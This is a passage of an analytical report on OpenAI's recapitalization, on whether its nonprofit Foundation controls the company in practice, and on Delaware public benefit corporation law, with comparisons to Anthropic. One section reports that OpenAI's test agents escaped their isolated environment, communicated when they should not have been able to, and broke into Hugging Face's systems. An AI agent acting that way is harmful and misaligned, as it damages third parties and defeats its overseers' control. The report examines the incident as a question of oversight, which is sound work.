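Moelis presumably studied these questions for Delaware, but Jennings's announcement includes neither a valuation nor the bank's findings. California relied on what OpenAI told it. In the New York hospital case, both sides' evidence about price was tested in public, and the judge gave his reasons. The attorneys general settled faster without a lawsuit, but the public has to take their word that the price was fair.

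### The attorneys general's defence and the critics' reply

Jennings defends the final deal by saying it met all three of her criteria. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she called it the result of "a long and intensive negotiation" that put safety first across OpenAI. She and Bonta had helped to stop the original plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. She later told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" if necessary.

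The attorneys general also had reasons to settle. A trial could have lasted years, and OpenAI's lawyers had signalled they might contest California's authority over a Delaware corporation. Under *Oberly*, a Delaware court might have upheld a deal the directors had approved at a fair price. Even Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan, though it still called the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the outcome was better than he had expected, because the attorneys general could hold the Foundation's directors to their duties.

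Critics object to the comparison with the December 2024 plan. They argue that OpenAI had a duty to show that restructuring would serve its mission better than its existing 2019 structure. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that capping returns at 100 times an investor's money hardly limited fundraising, so investors must have wanted a change of control for another reason. He did not account for the lower caps in later funding rounds, or for investors who had refused to put money into an unfamiliar structure. The critics' broader point is harder to rebut, because neither state published an analysis comparing the new structure with the 2019 one.

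Political pressure may also have affected the result. OpenAI executives had privately discussed leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Obsolete cites. Altman said he had told California Attorney General Rob Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave. But Bonta announced OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state alongside its commitments on safety and charitable assets, and the memorandum opens with several clauses about jobs and tax revenue. It also requires OpenAI to give 21 days' notice before moving its headquarters, the same as before changing its mission. Keeping jobs in California is an ordinary aim for a state official, but the charity is meant to benefit all of humanity.

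## Whether OpenAI's nonprofit controls the company in practice

California and Delaware accepted the 2025 recapitalization on the basis that the OpenAI Foundation would still control OpenAI Group. The Foundation has formal control through votes, appointment rights and vetoes. It appoints the company's directors, the company needs its written approval for a major merger or a change of mission, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release. Working control, the ability to use these powers, depends on whether the Foundation's directors know what the company is doing, have staff who can check it, are independent enough to object, and have a record of saying no.

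Regulators need evidence that the nonprofit controls the company in practice, because its formal powers are the same whether or not anyone uses them. If a safety committee reviews ten models and approves them all, the models may all have been safe, or the committee may have read only summaries written by the company's staff. A regulator could not tell which from the charter. For the same reason, the IRS's 1998 ruling on hospital joint ventures treated a nonprofit's dependence on its partner for information as a weakness.

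### Who sits on the two boards

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was at first the only director of the nonprofit Foundation who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board, and the Foundation had until late October 2026 to name another. In July 2026 it added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, but they joined both boards. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, to the Foundation's board only.

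The appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls it the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move, because it came while OpenAI was facing criticism over safety. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on OpenAI Group's board.

Christiano was an unlikely choice if OpenAI only wanted a reassuring name. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 15% over the next three years. He added that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee, where his vote counts for more than it does on the 11-member board.

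The directors' outside businesses may matter as much as the overlap. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a September review by lawyers and staff of two advocacy groups, counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. Together, those six could outvote the other five, who include Kolter and Christiano. If all six recused themselves from a decision that affected their businesses, the other five would decide. The outcome would therefore depend on OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy, the details of which OpenAI has not published.

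Overlap between the two boards also helps the nonprofit's directors stay informed, because those who sit on the company's board see its papers and can question its managers. Two of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and a wholly separate board could be just as poorly informed. The restructuring agreements try to solve this for Kolter by letting him observe OpenAI Group's board meetings without being a director.

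Critics want OpenAI's nonprofit to be more separate from the company. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". She pointed to the foundations that California's health insurers had to fund in the 1990s, which had their own boards. The comparison is imperfect because those foundations did not control the insurers. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark is a closer match because it controls a large drug company and, according to OpenAI's critics, has a fully independent board.

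### How often the committee has said no

The best public evidence of control in practice came on 12 May 2026, when Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said that the company had not resisted.

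Kolter testified under oath that the committee can slow a release and has done so. But he did not identify the models or explain the reasons for the delays in the passages that Not For Private Gain quotes. The committee existed before the recapitalization, so one or both delays may have happened under the old structure. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee's authority, or that the delays mattered very little to it. Waiting three days for a test result would be much weaker evidence of control than waiting two months while a competitor released its own model.

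The committee's best-known power, deciding whether a model can be released, applies only after the company has built and tested the model, and some of the danger can arise during that work. The restructuring agreements also make the committee responsible for overseeing safety practices in both development and deployment. To use that authority, the committee has to know what is happening inside the company even when nobody is asking for its approval.

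### The Foundation's staff

The Foundation had no full-time employees until March 2026, almost five months after the recapitalization. It then hired people to run its grant programmes, including the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads its work on AI resilience. By September it had not appointed a chief executive, and there was no public evidence that it employed anyone to oversee OpenAI Group. The committee's members are all part-time directors.

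The Foundation is entitled to free staff and technology from OpenAI Group under a support agreement that neither organisation has published. It may already be getting substantial help this way. But if that help comes from OpenAI Group employees who later return to their usual jobs, the committee is relying on the people it is supposed to check. The Foundation could easily afford to hire its own small staff, which would be better evidence of independence.

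Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified in Musk's case that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation does the research and ensures safety. Not For Private Gain objects that this leaves out the oversight role OpenAI accepted in the restructuring agreements. Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so his answer does not prove that he thinks it has no oversight role. However, the OpenAI Foundation's home page in autumn 2026 similarly described three grant programmes and did not explain how the Foundation oversees the company.

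On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Their findings could give the committee information that does not come from OpenAI's own staff. Their value for that purpose depends partly on whether the assessors can report directly to the committee and whether the committee can choose what they examine.

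### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took about a week to realise its agents were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had publicly reported the break-in. OpenAI has called the incident a possible "warning shot" about losing control of AI.

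According to Not For Private Gain, one OpenAI team had already noticed in May that agents were communicating when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 7 July, after fixing a related fault, OpenAI resumed the tests.

What this shows about the committee depends on what its members knew at the time:

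- If nobody told the committee about the warnings, it lacked the information it needed to oversee testing.
- If the committee knew and did not ask for more safeguards, it had the information but did not use its power.
- If the committee asked for safeguards and OpenAI Group did not adopt them, the company may have breached the restructuring agreements.
- If the committee received a reassuring but mistaken report, its main problem was that it had no staff of its own to check the report.

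The public record does not rule out any of these possibilities. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident, which is part of the committee's job but also means the committee may have to judge its own performance. TechCrunch reported in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered a question about his view of the company's safety practices.

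*Not For Private Gain* rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety matters. The incident is weak evidence for that rating because the rule covers directors' reasons, and staff made the known decisions about the tests, possibly without any director's knowledge. A company can also have poor security without putting profit first. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need board papers or messages showing that directors accepted a risk to increase revenue or launch earlier.

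It is also unclear what the committee considered before OpenAI released its next major model, Astra. In August OpenAI said that Astra might have reached a "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks, which required special safeguards under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to specify those safeguards before any model reached that level, but the policy did not yet do so. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training, announced new safeguards and released the model in early September. The committee has the final say on releases, so it presumably approved this one, but there is no public account of its reasons. OpenAI rewrote its safety framework after the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

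### The first annual report

OpenAI Group promised to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first anniversary of the recapitalization was 28 October 2026, and no report was publicly known by early December. OpenAI could argue that it can only report on a full year after that year ends, so a delay of a few weeks would not be a serious breach. If the report never appears, that would be the easiest breach to prove, because an attorney general would not need confidential evidence.

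A report could also answer questions about control in practice. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions, when the committee had required safeguards or delayed a model, and how the committee had learned of the incidents at the company. It also asked for figures on the committee's funding and staff, so that outsiders could compare them each year. OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing technical secrets. Even the number of models the committee had reviewed would help put its two formal delays in context.

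The annual report is separate from the technical report on the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. Not For Private Gain drew on the technical report for its September review, in which it wrote that it did not know whether the committee had played any role in the events that led to the incident.

### The investigations by Delaware and California

The two states that negotiated the restructuring agreements can demand the missing records. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that the Delaware Department of Justice had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. A subpoena demands evidence and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. By early December, no findings, lawsuit or settlement from the investigation were publicly known.

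Delaware's investigation is important because the Foundation is incorporated there, so Attorney General Jennings can enforce its directors' duties under state law. If the committee failed to do its job, she could ask for changes such as dedicated staff or more independent directors. She has less bargaining power than before the recapitalization closed, but OpenAI's wish to list its shares may restore some of it, since investors dislike an unresolved investigation into who controls a company.

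California's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state went further in November and sued OpenAI over the incident, as Myrow (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*.

### What the critics and OpenAI conclude

Not For Private Gain and the EyesOnOpenAI coalition have published the most detailed assessments of OpenAI's compliance. Both opposed the December 2024 plan to end nonprofit control and still think the final deal gave the public too little, so they are not neutral. But they have followed the restructuring agreements more closely than anyone else outside the state governments. Not For Private Gain rated 20 commitments in its September 2026 review.

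| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation keeps its Class N stock; the committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general; yearly training for directors on both boards |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; staff and resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors |
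| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | The annual report; a second nonprofit-only director, since appointed; committees of independent directors |

The reviewers' most common rating is "presumed compliant", which mostly means that they had seen no sign of a breach. The five commitments they rated compliant are mainly ones that anyone can check, such as where OpenAI has its headquarters and whether its Charter is still on its website. The commitments most relevant to whether the nonprofit controls the company in practice are harder to check from outside, and two of the three possible breaches directly concern them.

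EyesOnOpenAI takes a harsher view. The *Report Card*, which describes the coalition's May 2026 letter as its own, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". In that letter, the coalition asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to review whether its board could oversee the company, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Some of the coalition's evidence is about executives' financial interests and OpenAI's general conduct, which can support a case for stronger oversight but does not establish what the committee did or failed to do.

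OpenAI presents the close connection between the two organisations as an advantage. Taylor has argued that the Foundation will have more to spend on charity as the company succeeds. This is true, and it answers the complaint that the charity lost out financially, but it does little to resolve doubts about control. The Foundation gains whenever OpenAI's value rises, so it has a financial reason to let a release go ahead.

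On safety, OpenAI can point to the two formal delays, Christiano's appointment, the outside assessors and its decision to pause some of Astra's training. These are real steps, and a nonprofit with no influence would probably not have Christiano on its board. Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, OpenAI has shown that the committee has some influence over releases, but not that it effectively oversees how the company develops and tests its models.

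### What a stock market listing would change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, AP (2026) reported. In August, OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. New shareholders would then own part of a company whose board a charity appoints.

The Foundation's ordinary shares give it part of OpenAI Group's value, and its Class N stock gives it the power to appoint and remove directors. If OpenAI Group went public, it would normally sell new ordinary shares, which would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the company but not affect its Class N stock. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N shares, create another kind of stock that votes on directors, or change its charter in a way that harms the Class N holder.

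The Foundation's financial stake has probably already fallen. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%, worth about $190 billion. OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity, without saying where its own 5% would come from. The Foundation would end up with about 21.2% if OpenAI issued new shares, or about 17.3% if the shares all came from the Foundation.

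A smaller stake would make it easier for the other shareholders to remove directors against the Foundation's wishes. With a 26% stake, the Foundation can block a removal unless holders of about 90% of the other shares support it. The required share would be about 86% if the Foundation held 22.3%, and 67% if it had sold all its ordinary shares. Even then, the Foundation alone would choose the replacements.

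The Foundation could therefore sell its whole financial stake and still control the board, as Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. It would still appoint directors and approve changes to the mission, and its committee would keep its safety powers if the contract granting them remained in force. It would also have a great deal of cash, since at the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

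If the Foundation sold its OpenAI shares, it could put safety first, as it is supposed to, without losing billions of dollars when it delayed a model. Its grants would also no longer depend on one company's share price. EyesOnOpenAI has already urged it to diversify in case the AI boom ends. But the Foundation would give up any later rise in OpenAI's value, including the gains from AGI that the old profit caps were meant to send to the nonprofit. The directors who sit on both boards would also still have their duties to OpenAI Group and any financial interests of their own.

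Investors may object to a charity that can halt the company's main product without sharing the loss. Bracy and Aguilar of EyesOnOpenAI asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI disclosed these risks. They noted that the company's certificate of incorporation does not define the "safety and security decisions" on which the mission comes first. A definition would help investors estimate the risk and help the attorneys general decide when the committee should have acted.

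The listing could weaken working control even if the Class N stock did not change. Once the shares trade publicly, their price would react within minutes to any decision to delay a model, and thousands of employees and investors would see how much they had lost. In November 2023, the nonprofit's directors reversed a decision they had the right to make because staff threatened to walk out. A listing would also make some of the missing evidence public, because OpenAI would have to tell investors who controls the company, and they could sue if that description was misleading.

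## Public benefit corporations: the duty to weigh profit against purpose

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), so the same short part of that state's corporate law governs their directors. It requires them to weigh profit against a stated purpose, and it gives very few people the right to challenge how they do so. A stock-market listing greatly increases that number. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, while OpenAI Group is still private.

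### The Delaware statute

The rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Under section 362, a PBC is meant to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner" and must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. This can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. Almost any lawful business could name one, and no official judges whether it is specific enough.

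Section 365 requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and the company's named public benefit. It assigns no weights, so a board may give the public benefit a lot of weight in one decision and very little in the next.

The same section then protects directors in three ways:

- They owe no duty to the people the benefit is supposed to help. A company may promise to cure diseases, but patients cannot sue its directors for neglecting medicine.
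- A balancing decision meets their duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". One sensible person who would have approved it is enough.
- Unless directors had a conflict of interest, failing to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, except where the certificate provides otherwise. Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict.

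Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most do, but they cannot do so for bad faith or disloyalty. A court could therefore find that independent directors had failed to balance profit against purpose and still be unable to make them pay damages.

Section 366 requires the company to give stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. Because the board picks both the objectives and the standards, a lab could set a goal of publishing ten safety papers, report publishing twelve, and leave out a dangerous release. The statute does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, though the certificate or bylaws can.

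Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that AI companies would measure the right things. She said in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" might not even ask the right questions about public benefit.

### Who may sue, and what a listing changes

Only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires that the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

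| Value of the company | Minimum stake if unlisted | Minimum stake if listed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $100 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $2 million |

At OpenAI Group's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 2% stake is worth about $17 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each own at least that much, but a group of worried former employees almost certainly does not.

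Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), so the $2 million threshold was about 24,100 shares. A thousand people with 25 shares each could have met it together. A threshold of two per cent of the company would have required roughly 340 million shares, worth about $28 billion, or some 14,000 times as much.

Non-voting shares count toward the statute's ownership threshold for suing. Amazon and Google hold 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic in non-voting stock, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), so either could sue. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to protect Anthropic's mission, apparently could not sue alone, because its single share has no economic rights and is neither 2% of the stock nor worth $2 million.

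A low ownership threshold partly answers the objection that shareholders have no reason to sue a company for favouring them too much, because someone who cares more about AI safety than about returns can now buy enough stock to bring a claim. But a shareholder who sues on a company's behalf must ordinarily have owned stock when the board made the decision, so someone who bought shares after a reckless release would usually be too late to challenge it.

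Plaintiffs cannot avoid the threshold by claiming a personal loss instead of suing on the company's behalf. In the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), section 367 was headed "Derivative suits", meaning suits on a company's behalf. The legislature amended the section in 2020, and it now covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action".

### What a plaintiff would have to prove

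No court is known to have decided a balancing claim on its merits, so what a plaintiff would have to prove must be worked out from the statute and general Delaware law. One reason for the lack of rulings is that PBCs have been on the stock market for only a short time. The listed ones include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all far smaller than Anthropic.

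A plaintiff with enough shares must first meet a requirement that applies to every suit on a company's behalf. Because the decision to sue belongs to the board, the plaintiff must either ask the directors to bring the suit or show that at least half of them could not consider the request impartially. Many shareholder suits fail at this stage.

To overcome the protection in section 365, the plaintiff would then have to prove that the directors lacked important information, had a personal interest in the outcome, or made a decision that no sensible person would have approved. Disagreeing with how the directors balanced profit against purpose would not be enough.

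Much of the evidence would be hard to get. Delaware lets shareholders inspect company records if they have a proper reason, but since 2025 it has limited inspection mainly to formal documents such as minutes and papers given to directors. Shareholders usually couldn't inspect a safety team's chat messages. The remedy is also uncertain, because a company that released a model too early may have made money from it, leaving shareholders no obvious loss to recover. A court order to withdraw the model or reconsider the decision would be more useful than damages.

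### The case for the form and the case against it

The best argument for the PBC is that it lets directors give up profit openly. The two controlling shareholders of craigslist, a classified-advertising site, wanted to run it as a community service and adopted a takeover defence to protect that culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down the defence, holding that directors of a for-profit corporation could not defend a policy that openly aimed not to maximise the company's value for stockholders. A PBC's directors could at least have argued that the community service was the company's stated benefit.

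The difference is greatest when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. The directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. If Twitter had been a PBC, they could have weighed the public's interest against the price. An AI lab's board might have to decide whether to sell to a careless buyer.

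According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. An ordinary corporation may give to charity, but courts expect its gifts to be reasonable. A PBC's directors could defend a gift this large much more easily.

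PBC status adds less in day-to-day business. Courts rarely question a decision by an ordinary corporation's board if the directors can link it to long-term value, so an AI company without PBC status could delay a model because a disaster would ruin its reputation. PBC status matters when safety costs money and has no such business reason.

The main argument against the form is that the same protection covers directors who always choose profit. Not For Private Gain called the duty to the public benefit "toothless in practice". It also argued that a PBC's directors have the same duty to balance whether a nonprofit or investors elect them. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for choosing profit, their replacements would have the same duty in the same circumstances, and might conclude that they had to make the same choice.

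That last step goes too far, because section 365 would also protect replacement directors who chose safety. The duty is so loose that directors' own priorities largely decide the outcome, so the choice of directors matters more at a PBC than the duty does. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added unusual rules for choosing directors.

### Anthropic's trust and its securities filing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, describes "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of common stock.

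| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but together only 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
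| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class T directors hold four of the seven board seats, but the trust's majority is weaker than that suggests. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three directors by itself and the shareholders elect another three, with the founders' votes deciding. The trust nominates the seventh, who may have the tie-breaking vote, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. In a serious dispute, the trust and the founders could therefore each replace three directors, but neither could fill the last seat alone.

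*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic states in the filing that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trustees influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, they cannot halt a model's release. If they thought a model was too dangerous, they could remove the directors who had approved it, but the model might be released before they finished doing so.

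Lichtenberg names the four trustees in office at the time of the filing: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, and Zinner reports that they serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in the trust, yet none of the four made a career in it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

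The trustees have one advantage over the OpenAI Foundation's directors, which is that delaying a model costs the trust no money, because its share pays nothing and the trustees cannot sell it. The Foundation would lose billions of dollars if a delay cut OpenAI's value. But Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general supervises the trust's use of its powers as California's and Delaware's supervise the Foundation's.

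It is harder to establish how the trust's powers can change. Under the certificate in force before the listing, as loops explained, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. The remaining rules are in the unpublished trust agreement. The 2023 article on Harvard's corporate governance forum that introduced the trust described a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' agreement.

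Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's new structure as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is well protected against outside investors but not against the people who run the company. The founders and employees would have a legal way to get the result that OpenAI's staff got in November 2023 by threatening to resign.

One argument for giving insiders this power is that trustees who choose their own successors could drift from the mission or make a mistake, and nobody else could correct them. Employees of a company that recruits people worried about AI may also care more about the mission than an outside shareholder does. But after the listing they can easily sell their shares, so they too have a reason to dislike a delay that lowers the share price.

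The balance will change as the founders leave. Their special share ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven still in the company that holds it, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

Public shareholders have little say under either arrangement. Anthropic warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, and it qualifies as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors. Gadinis thinks being public could still add as much accountability as the formal structure, because investors will keep asking questions that the company has to answer. Misleading answers could lead to securities-fraud claims, which do not depend on PBC status.

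### How xAI left the form

A company can also stop being a PBC. When Delaware created the form in 2013, a company needed the votes of 90% of its shares to adopt it, and a PBC needed two-thirds to give it up. Stockholders who objected to adopting it also had appraisal rights, meaning they could have a court set a fair price for their shares and make the company buy them. The legislature later reduced the 90% to two-thirds, and in 2020 it repealed these special voting and appraisal rules. Now the board proposes either change and a simple majority of the voting stock approves it, unless the certificate requires more.

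Musk's xAI gave up its Nevada benefit status in May 2024, about 14 months after the company was formed, and did not take it back when it merged with his social network, X, in March 2025. The company did not announce the change, which became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from Nevada state records. By then Musk had been suing OpenAI for a year over its departure from its nonprofit structure. Since the SpaceX merger, xAI has been part of an ordinary for-profit company. No shareholder is publicly known to have sued over xAI's decision to give up benefit status.

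For 15 months, almost nobody outside xAI noticed that its directors' legal duties had changed. This is some evidence that the duties had not affected the company's visible behaviour. But xAI is an extreme case because Musk controls it, and a founder who can choose every director will get much the same board whether or not the company is a public benefit corporation.

Leaving would be harder for other labs, to different degrees. OpenAI Group cannot change its mission without the OpenAI Foundation's approval. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% would be enough to win an ordinary vote, but the board would have to propose the amendment first. The three directors whom the trust alone elects could object at that stage, and the seventh director's vote could decide the matter.

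### OpenAI Group's mission-only clause

Not For Private Gain notes that, on safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation replaces the balancing duty with a duty to consider only the mission. The attorneys general obtained this condition during their review. The ordinary statute lets directors admit that money influenced a release, because stockholders' financial interests are one of the three things they must balance. If OpenAI's directors admitted this about a safety or security decision, it would be evidence of a breach, because the clause makes that reason unlawful.

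An investor might argue that the clause is invalid because Section 365 requires a PBC's board to balance profit against purpose, and a certificate cannot contradict the statute. OpenAI could answer that Delaware law lets a certificate limit directors' powers, that everyone who bought shares could read the clause, and that stockholders who accept it have in effect settled the balance for safety decisions in advance. OpenAI's argument seems stronger, particularly because the clause covers only some decisions, but no court has ruled on the question.

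The clause may also be easier to enforce. Section 367 restricts suits "to enforce the balancing requirement", and a suit over OpenAI's clause would enforce a different duty. On that reading, a stockholder with a single share could sue on the company's behalf. Section 365 protects decisions that involve balancing, so directors might not be able to rely on it here. Courts would still defer to them as they do to any informed and independent board, unless they knowingly ignored the company's certificate.

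Ordinary stockholders would rarely want to bring such a case, since putting safety first is likely to cost them money. The OpenAI Foundation has the strongest reason to bring one, and if its directors did nothing, the attorneys general could act against them for neglecting the charity's purpose. At Anthropic, the trust can remove directors, but no public official can make it do so.

### A release over the safety staff's objection

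*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Suppose a listed PBC worth $500 billion is about to release a model. Its safety staff report that the model can help attackers break into hospital networks, and they ask for eight more weeks to work on safeguards. The delay would make the company miss its revenue target by $2 billion. The directors read the report, question the people who wrote it, and vote to release the model on time with some extra monitoring. The minutes record the revenue target as a reason.

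Under the ordinary statute, shareholders who together held $2 million of stock could sue and would almost certainly lose. The directors were informed, because they had read the objection. Their own shares might rise after the release, but owning stock does not give them a conflict of interest. Some sensible people would have approved the release, for instance because rival models could already do the same thing. The revenue target was a legitimate consideration. The hospitals could not sue under PBC law and would have to rely on laws that apply to any company, such as negligence.

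Other facts would help the shareholders. If most of the directors were due bonuses for meeting the target, they would have a personal interest in the decision and lose the protection of section 365. If the minutes showed that nobody had mentioned the public benefit or the hospitals, the shareholders could argue that the board had not balanced anything. If the chief executive had hidden the staff's report, the board would not have been informed. But directors may generally rely in good faith on what executives tell them, so the claim would mainly be against the chief executive.

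A board that had never arranged to hear about safety problems would face greater legal risk, though not because the company is a PBC. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no system for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk. Directors of every Delaware corporation have this duty of oversight, and for an AI lab it may be more useful to a plaintiff than the duty to balance.

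If the company were OpenAI Group, the same minutes would be the plaintiff's best evidence. Releasing a model that could help attack hospitals is plainly a safety decision, so the directors would not have been allowed to consider the $2 billion. Their best defence would be OpenAI's usual argument that it needs money to carry out its mission. If a court accepted that argument without limits, the clause would add nothing to the ordinary statute. To preserve the clause's purpose, a judge could ask whether the directors would have released the model on that date without a revenue target.

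The Safety and Security Committee could also have ordered the eight-week delay itself, whatever OpenAI Group's directors wanted. If the committee had read the staff's report and approved the release anyway, the attorneys general would have to show either that money had also influenced its members or that they had neglected their duties. That would be much harder than relying on the directors' minutes.

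Few boards would write minutes as frank as these. A well-advised board would record only reasons connected with the mission, such as the model's value to hospitals that want to find their own weaknesses. An investigator would then have to look at the other papers the directors had when they voted. The board would find it hard to explain why the papers for a safety decision included a forecast of lost sales.

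## Misleading safety claims: consumer protection and disclosure law

The directors of a public benefit corporation can often put revenue ahead of safety without breaking corporate law. But if the company tells customers that it puts safety first, it may break consumer protection law, which applies to a business whatever its legal form. A court in such a case compares what the company told the public with what it did, and asks whether the difference mattered to consumers. The court does not have to decide what the company's purpose is or who controls it.

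### What counts as deception

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, which courts generally follow, deception has three elements:

1. The company said, did or left out something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

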